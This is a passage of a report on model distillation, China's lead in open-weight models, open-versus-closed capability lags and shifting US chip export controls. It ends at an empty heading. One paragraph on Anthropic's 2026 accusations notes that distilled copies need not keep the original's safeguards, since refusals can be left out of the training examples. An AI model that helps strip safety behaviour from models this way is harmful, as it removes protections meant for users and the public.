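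The students were six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 29 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest method that would work. They put 59,029 questions to one of Google's reasoning models, Gemini Flash Thinking, and saved its reasoning. They then cut the set to 1,000, mainly by dropping questions that an ordinary Qwen model could already answer and by favouring long reasoning from many fields. Training took about seven hours of chip time, or $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek had assumed. That figure excludes the cost of Gemini's answers and of the base model, which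 Alibaba had already paid for. They also found a simple way to make the finished model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, their software added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and corrected a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent.

Both teams used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, so their results are fairly easy to compare. The scores are percentages.

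| Model | Where its long reasoning came from | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | It had none | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Its own reinforcement learning | 47 | 55 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from Gemini, with "Wait" added | 57 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 73 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly its own reinforcement learning | 80 | 72 |

For a small model, copying was cheaper than reinforcement learning and worked better. DeepSeek produced the second model in the table by running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen, and it scored 26 points below the distilled version on the AIME. DeepSeek's earliest attempts at reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, had brought no meaningful gain on that test.

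Mathematical reasoning transferred more completely than scientific knowledge. On the AIME, the distilled Qwen closed 86 per cent of the gap between the ordinary Qwen and R1. On GPQA, which also requires factual knowledge, it closed 58 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that beat GPT-4o at mathematics scored 34 per cent on GPQA, compared with GPT-4o's 50 per cent.

### Why the later results were so much better

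The newer base models had learned more before distillation. Size doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's smallest student was no bigger than the GPT-2 in the 2023 experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that Qwen's main training, on trillions of tokens, had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that training on their 1,000 examples "just activates" an ability it already had. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a similar remark about DeepSeek's own base model, which had been trained on large amounts of mathematics and code.

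Some of the s1 results support this explanation. Only 54 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student model was probably learning a way of working more than the answers. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 hours of chip time instead of seven, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem out of 30. The choice of examples mattered more than the number, since picking 1,000 at random lowered the score from 50 per cent to 37. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 experiment again, treats the explanation as settled and describes reasoning ability as "latent in pretrained weights".

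That is probably too strong, because the teacher also matters. Each student scored a little below its teacher on the AIME. The s1 model came within about 3 points of Gemini, and the distilled Qwen within about 7 points of R1. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a better version, s1.1, which used reasoning from R1 instead of Gemini (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

The developers could also now copy a model's reasoning. In 2023 they had ChatGPT's finished replies, which showed what a good answer looks like but little about how to reach one. A reasoning model's output includes its false starts and checks. A model trained on this output can use the same methods on problems it has never seen, which it can't do with a fact about a film or a football club.

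The tests also changed between 2023 and 2025. Competition mathematics is a fairly narrow skill, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that narrow skills copy well. Much of the apparent contradiction between the 2023 and 2025 results disappears when similar skills are compared. The 2023 conclusion about broad knowledge still looks right, but it had little bearing on reasoning, which turned out to be more valuable to copy.

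### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepted that leading laboratories routinely and legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones, but objected to competitors using the method to acquire abilities they had not paid to develop. It also warned that the copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In the 2023 experiments, students that imitated ChatGPT picked up its habit of avoiding toxic replies, but a developer who doesn't want refusals can leave them out of the training examples.

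Anthropic made further accusations in June, this time against operators it linked to Alibaba. SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition with China, lists the alleged exchanges by company in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods.

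On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained from American models.

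The point about cost is reasonable, since the price of a training run never includes everything that made it possible. The claim that R1 was distilled from American models is weaker. The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of them did not exist when R1 came out in January 2025. GPT-5, for example, came out that August, after even the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and some of the listed models could have contributed to those. The advisory does not separate the versions, so it can't show how much American models contributed to the original R1.

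China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

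American developers have certainly trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones. The s1.1 model is one case, and another is Bespoke-32B, which the start-up Bespoke Labs trained on 17,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The ministry is defending the technique, while Anthropic is objecting to its use without permission, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. American and Chinese officials had a chance to settle this when they met in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

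That account comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story of 17 November. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil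 American models.

### How much of China's progress came from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure for distillation's contribution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the American disclosures don't measure its contribution to Chinese AI as a whole.

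The number of exchanges alone can't establish how much a lab gained from them. A thousand well-chosen examples nearly doubled Qwen's AIME score, and the next 58,000 added almost nothing. So DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges could have been very valuable, while Alibaba's 28.8 million could have been mostly redundant.

There is no single correct way to divide the credit for a copied ability into percentages for the base model and the examples, because each makes the other more useful. The 2023 experiments suggest that good examples do little for a weak base model, and the later ones show that a strong base model reasons much better with good examples.

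The best evidence of original work in R1 is R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatically checked answers without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have already absorbed ChatGPT's output from the web. DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's output in the final phase of the base model's training, but this denial covers only one phase and one company. DeepSeek also applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 reasoning existed to copy. That model solved 22 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 8 per cent for Alibaba's own finished version. So the method works without a reasoning model to imitate, though R1 scored much higher, at 80 per cent.

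The case that distillation was central is stronger for later models and for work with software tools. Anthropic says the operators linked to Alibaba targeted Claude's skill at software engineering and long tasks. Reinforcement learning is slow in these areas, so a teacher model's worked examples would save the most time there. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is one of China's best models and nearly equals Fable 5. SCSP puts it at 158 and Fable 5 at 163 on an index that combines more than 50 tests.

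SCSP itself warns that such scores can't separate copying from original engineering, and recognises that Chinese developers have made real engineering gains. On the public evidence, distillation is better described as "one factor" in R1 than as "the core". Distillation may have mattered much more for the 2026 models, but only the companies know how much.

### Aschenbrenner's moat

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories had to protect their models' weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the methods for building the models. He considered the secrets more urgent. Because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, he expected the gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models to widen. He thought a few American laboratories would have "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more" unless their secrets leaked.

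He also expected the secrets to leak, and wrote that without much better security the United States would lose key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He considered this the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and pointed to a recent arrest over AI code stolen from Google and to careless talk at San Francisco parties.

By his own figures, algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold advantage is a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage a four-year lead. At that rate, the four months between o1 and R1 amount to an advantage of about 1.5 times. OpenAI had kept its method secret, much as he wanted, but secrecy gave it little advantage because a capable competitor could work out an equivalent.

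China did acquire a key method within the two years he forecast, so that part of the forecast, including its timing, rates as "predicted". The route was mostly different from the one he expected. DeepSeek had a strong base model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm that researchers had described openly in 2024, and after January 2025 anyone could read DeepSeek's recipe. Nothing published shows that DeepSeek stole o1's method, but successful espionage leaves little public trace, so spies may have helped too.

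Distillation is a clearer miss, because Aschenbrenner did not include a model's answers among the assets he wanted to protect. Answers are harder to guard than weights because a company has to sell them to earn money. The agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, which could make the product worse for honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

He could fairly reply that the moat depended on good security, which the laboratories never had. But he expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and SCSP's figures suggest a much smaller lead. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 that November. The 5-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is about a quarter of the roughly 21 points that the best American score has gained since January 2025.

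Normal-technology forecasters wrote less about copying than AGI-race forecasters did, though distillation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that developers were under pressure to make models smaller. Toner, Xiao and Ding took Chinese developers' reliance on American research as a sign that China was far behind, but access to that research also made it easier for those developers to catch up.

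## How did Chinese developers come to lead in open-weight models?

Chinese developers caught up with American reasoning models and published many of their own. Since the end of 2024, they have made the best models that anyone can download, and their models are also among the most used. American companies still sell access to better models, which the best open models trail by about four to ten months, depending on the estimate.

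### Downloads, derived models and research papers

Most figures on use come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models there. Total downloads of Chinese models passed the American total in late July 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

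These download counts are rough. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, even one from an automated software test, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may be counted only once, however heavily it uses the model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and test, get about three-quarters of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which leave out repeat downloads. It put China's share of 2025 downloads of new models at 44 per cent and America's at 28 per cent, according to The Decoder.

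Newer figures are larger and harder to interpret. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, the month of a major release. Six months at that rate would total less than a billion, so Alibaba's figure probably covers more models, more websites or both.

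A derived model is better evidence of use, because someone has put work into adapting the original. Developers tag their versions with the name of the parent model, and Hugging Face counts the tags. Its summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times the number derived from all of Meta's models. It lists 82,506 derived from Google's models. Tags can mislead too, and Lambert and Brand attribute an unusual jump in Qwen's share in June 2024 to spam.

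Academic papers give a check that doesn't depend on Hugging Face. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) recorded which models appear in published studies of language models. Among papers that used only one family of models, 22 per cent used Qwen, 1.9 per cent used Google's open Gemma models and 0.7 per cent used OpenAI's open gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices.

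The Chinese lead is much less even across model sizes than the totals suggest. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes, and in May 2026 an American model had the most lifetime downloads in four of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, while the most popular Qwen model in its class had 4.4 million. Chinese models led among very small models, where Qwen dominates, and very large ones, where DeepSeek does. Lifetime totals favour older models such as Llama 3.1, but gpt-oss came out only in August 2025.

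### Four months behind, or eight?

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which it could plausibly have matched the best model of any kind. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This test was lenient, because the open model had to win in only 5 per cent of the simulations that Epoch AI ran to allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the lag grows to six months.

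CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results, using a scale on which every 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good, so on a task V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

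By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate differs mainly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public science test, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results.

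Other comparisons show the same split. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results deserve more weight. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of 4 to 7 months for the same skills. Six to eight months is a fair summary for 2026, though nobody outside the American companies can test their unreleased models.

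### From Qwen to Kimi K3

When Alibaba released its first Qwen models in 2023, most developers were building on open models from Meta or the French company Mistral. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Qwen2.5 came in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, so a developer could start with a small model on a laptop and move to a larger one on a server without switching to another model family.

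DeepSeek concentrated on a few very large models. Its V3, released in December 2024, put China ahead of America among open models on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 followed a month later. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models towards open ones between February and July 2025. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's open Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, open or closed.

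In 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, overtook one another every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Washington at its release. Government testers were less impressed by its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. Kimi K3 beat the previous best open model overall but never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so about 20 times.

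The table shows Epoch AI's scores and estimates of training compute for some of these models, with three closed American models for comparison.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
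| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | No estimate | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using less than a tenth of its estimated compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the source of some of the compute savings is disputed because American companies say that Chinese developers distilled American models. But much of the savings comes from design choices that DeepSeek published.

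### Two ways to save computing

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, nearly every layer works like this:

1. The layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token.
2. For each token, a scoring function rates the 256 experts and picks the best eight.
3. The layer runs those eight and the shared one, then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher ratings.

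V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴, the figure in the table. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much computation, but it would also have been somewhat better, so the true saving is smaller than 18-fold. The design doesn't save memory, because all 671 billion parameters still have to be loaded. This suits a company with a rack of chips and thousands of users much better than a hobbyist.

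The second saving is in the memory a model uses to generate text. For every earlier token, each layer stores a "key", used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to use if it is relevant. Each layer does this in many parallel units called heads. The stored data grows with the length of the text and often limits how many people one chip can serve at once.

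A DeepSeek-V3 layer has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and 128 in each value. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, avoids this in three steps:

1. The layer compresses the information for all the heads into one list of 512 numbers, and adds 64 that record the token's position.
2. It stores only those 576 numbers.
3. When the model looks back, learned matrices recover what each head needs from the short list.

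That is a 57-fold reduction. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a 100,000-token document takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. Other developers also had ways to avoid storing everything, so V3's advantage over real competitors was smaller. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, in which groups of heads share keys and values, would need about 52 gigabytes for the same document.

### Why publish?

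A company that gives away its main product needs another way to earn money. Alibaba can sell cloud computing to developers who build on Qwen, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as a strategy for building an ecosystem and infrastructure. Smaller companies have more to gain from being noticed. Analysts at theCUBE Research think these companies release open models to establish technical credibility and attract customers for paid access.

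*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Luong also argues that openness helps Chinese laboratories work near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. Open release also suits a company short of chips because foreign users can run the model on their own chips, without sending their data to China.

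Chinese developers still restrict some of their models. Alibaba sells access to some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, without publishing their weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, but according to TechInformed, the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

American developers had less reason to publish their models' weights, since customers were already paying for their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta was the main exception, but its Llama 4, released in April 2025, flopped. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Llama's share of the tokens that leading open models processed fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Interconnects' *8 plots that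 explain the state of open models* calls 2025 "the end of Llama". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

Meta's retreat widened a lead that China already had. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of every American open model more than three months before Llama 4 came out. Other American developers have kept publishing open-weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron models have many users, and in July 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 952 billion parameters. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists it as the largest open-weight release of the preceding month.

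### What the forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner predicted that open source would have "a much harder time competing". He reasoned that start-ups and open projects had kept up only because the leading labs used to publish their methods. He expected the next advances to stay secret, especially a way around the shortage of training text.

By this report's grades, Aschenbrenner judged it unlikely that open models would stay close to the frontier, but they did. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so a lag of four months in early 2026 means that keeping up had become only slightly harder. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks this prediction "Wrong" and calls it his one clear miss. A commenter objected that open models are still far behind and that investors plainly believe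 closed ones have an advantage. The commenter is right that the very best models have stayed closed, but Aschenbrenner had also predicted that open models were unlikely to stay close behind them.

His reasoning holds up better than his conclusion. He was right that outsiders can keep up when someone publishes the methods, and DeepSeek did publish them. He even linked to a January 2024 DeepSeek post to support his point that mixture-of-experts designs save computing. But he treated that saving as evidence of how fast algorithms improve, and didn't ask why a Chinese company was sharing the design freely.

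In June 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding reported Chinese researchers' estimate that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview that month, Ding put the lag behind GPT-3 at one and a half to two years. These estimates were reasonable for 2023. DeepSeek-V3 passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index 21 months after GPT-4's release. But the estimates were out of date by January 2025, when R1 matched o1 four months after o1's release. The three had allowed that China might recover, so a Chinese recovery rates as "named as a possibility", though they clearly didn't expect one so soon.

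They also compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The comparison still partly holds, since Chinese laboratories followed OpenAI into reasoning models and still need American chips. But DeepSeek's attention method was new, and American researchers now build on Qwen. The article's central claim, that China was not about to surge ahead, still holds for the frontier as a whole.

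The forecasters did not foresee that China would lead in open models. Ding said in the interview that open-source techniques for spreading AI faster "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". He also thought that China's best laboratories, inside companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, had too many commercial targets to experiment freely. DeepSeek fits that explanation well, because it belonged to a hedge fund and had no such targets.

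Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, made the opposite forecast in a leaked memo, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Meta's first Llama model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were already adapting it for a few hundred dollars. Sernau argued that these volunteers would improve small models faster than Google could improve large ones, and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

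He was right that open models would stay close, so he is rated "predicted" for the event that Aschenbrenner missed. He was mostly wrong about how they would do it. The best open models of 2026 come from companies that train enormous models from scratch, and Meta, which he named as the clear winner, has largely left the field. He was also wrong about the money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the same newsletter, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion and wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for, so his argument about price may now get a fairer test.

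### Could China lose the lead?

Chinese developers depend on American chips, often in rented data centres outside China, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their access to them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay that model into 2027.

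On its own, doubling the time between a company's releases from six months to a year adds only three months to its average lag, because the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six. It adds less to China's lag as a whole if other Chinese companies release at other times. The bigger risk is that the new models will also be weaker when released, because their developers had less computing power for training and experiments.

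In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate how much computing power the United States and China will have. If Washington enforces strict controls, they expect American computing power to rise from 6 times the total available to Chinese firms to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could reach 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or fall to 5 if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, they expect the ratio to peak at 7 in 2027 and then fall to between 3 and 5.

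More efficient designs can make up for some of this. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. But once such designs are published, they help American companies too.

Ahmed (2026) warns in a Tom's Hardware analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could lag closed models by up to nine months. CAISI had already measured an eight-month lag in the spring, when Chinese models were well ahead of other open ones. A longer lag behind closed models would not by itself end China's lead in open ones. That would require an American or European developer to release a better open model, and the companies best able to do so earn their money from models they keep closed.

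If one did, users might switch quickly. Meta had the most downloads of any open-model developer in early 2025, and Qwen had passed it by September.

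## Why did US rules on selling AI chips to China keep reversing?

The American chips that Chinese developers depend on have been under export controls since 2022, but the rules have changed direction several times since January 2025. The US government adopted worldwide limits on AI chip exports, then abandoned them. It stopped Nvidia from selling China a deliberately weakened chip, allowed the sales three months later, and by the end of 2025 had agreed to allow sales of a chip more than six times as powerful. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

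The government can change chip controls quickly because the executive branch writes them without a vote in Congress or public consultation. Lobbying and trade talks explain much of the loosening. Few of the approved chips reached Chinese companies, mainly because Beijing held them back.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and, with other departments, who gets one. Its rules also cover the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. An application's chances depend heavily on the review policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", where officials start from a refusal, or case-by-case review, where they weigh each application.

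BIS classifies chips mainly by "total processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000.

When export rules set a fixed threshold, manufacturers have a reason to design chips that fall just outside it. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed the parameters, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also began to require licences for controlled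 chips going to any company headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the chips were to be delivered, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scores only about 2,400, but its memory is more than 80 per cent as fast as the H200's. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, so the H20 was much better at running reasoning models than you would expect from its score.

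The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security issue rules without the advance notice and public comment that most federal regulations need. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales to China possible, took effect the day it was published.

### Four years of changes

BIS published most of the decisions below as rules or notices. The public learned of the H20 decisions and the revenue share from Nvidia and from officials' remarks.

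| Date | What changed | Official reason | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Exporters need licences to send powerful AI chips to China, and later to Chinese companies abroad | Keep advanced computing from China's military | Biden administration |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world | Protect advanced AI while supplying trusted countries | Biden administration |
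| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell H20s to China | Chinese supercomputers might use them | Members of Congress from both parties |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Burden on American companies and harm to foreign relations | Chip companies and foreign governments |
| July 2025 | Nvidia may sell H20s again | Keep Chinese developers on American technology | Nvidia |
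| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15 per cent of revenue from such sales | Give the government a share | Donald Trump |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | BIS will consider H200 sales case by case, with a 25 per cent payment | Preserve American leadership in AI | Nvidia |
| 19 November 2026 | Large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies needs a licence | Stop companies getting round the controls | Treasury and the National Security Council |
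| December 2026 | Three bills before Congress would ban sales of stronger chips and tighten enforcement | Close gaps in the controls | Members of Congress from both parties |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, came out five days before Joe Biden left office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. It exempted eighteen allies and small orders. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule.

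Officials did not formally repeal the abandoned rule for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies outside China still needed licences. That requirement dated from November 2023 and did not depend on the abandoned rule.

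The H20 reversal was faster. The administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The 15 per cent payment followed in August. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government.

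The implementing rule of January 2026 covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders and that the Chinese buyer will screen remote users. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

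An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that this lets the government collect its money, because the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country for testing. The payment may take this form because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The rule includes little explanation of how selling chips to China would strengthen American leadership. Most of its conditions are meant to limit the damage from those sales by protecting American supplies and stopping China's computing power from overtaking that of the United States.

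The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A company now needs a licence to supply chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had nearly three times that much. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked data centres, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

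The bills before Congress would go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill on 3 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

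### How many chips reached China?

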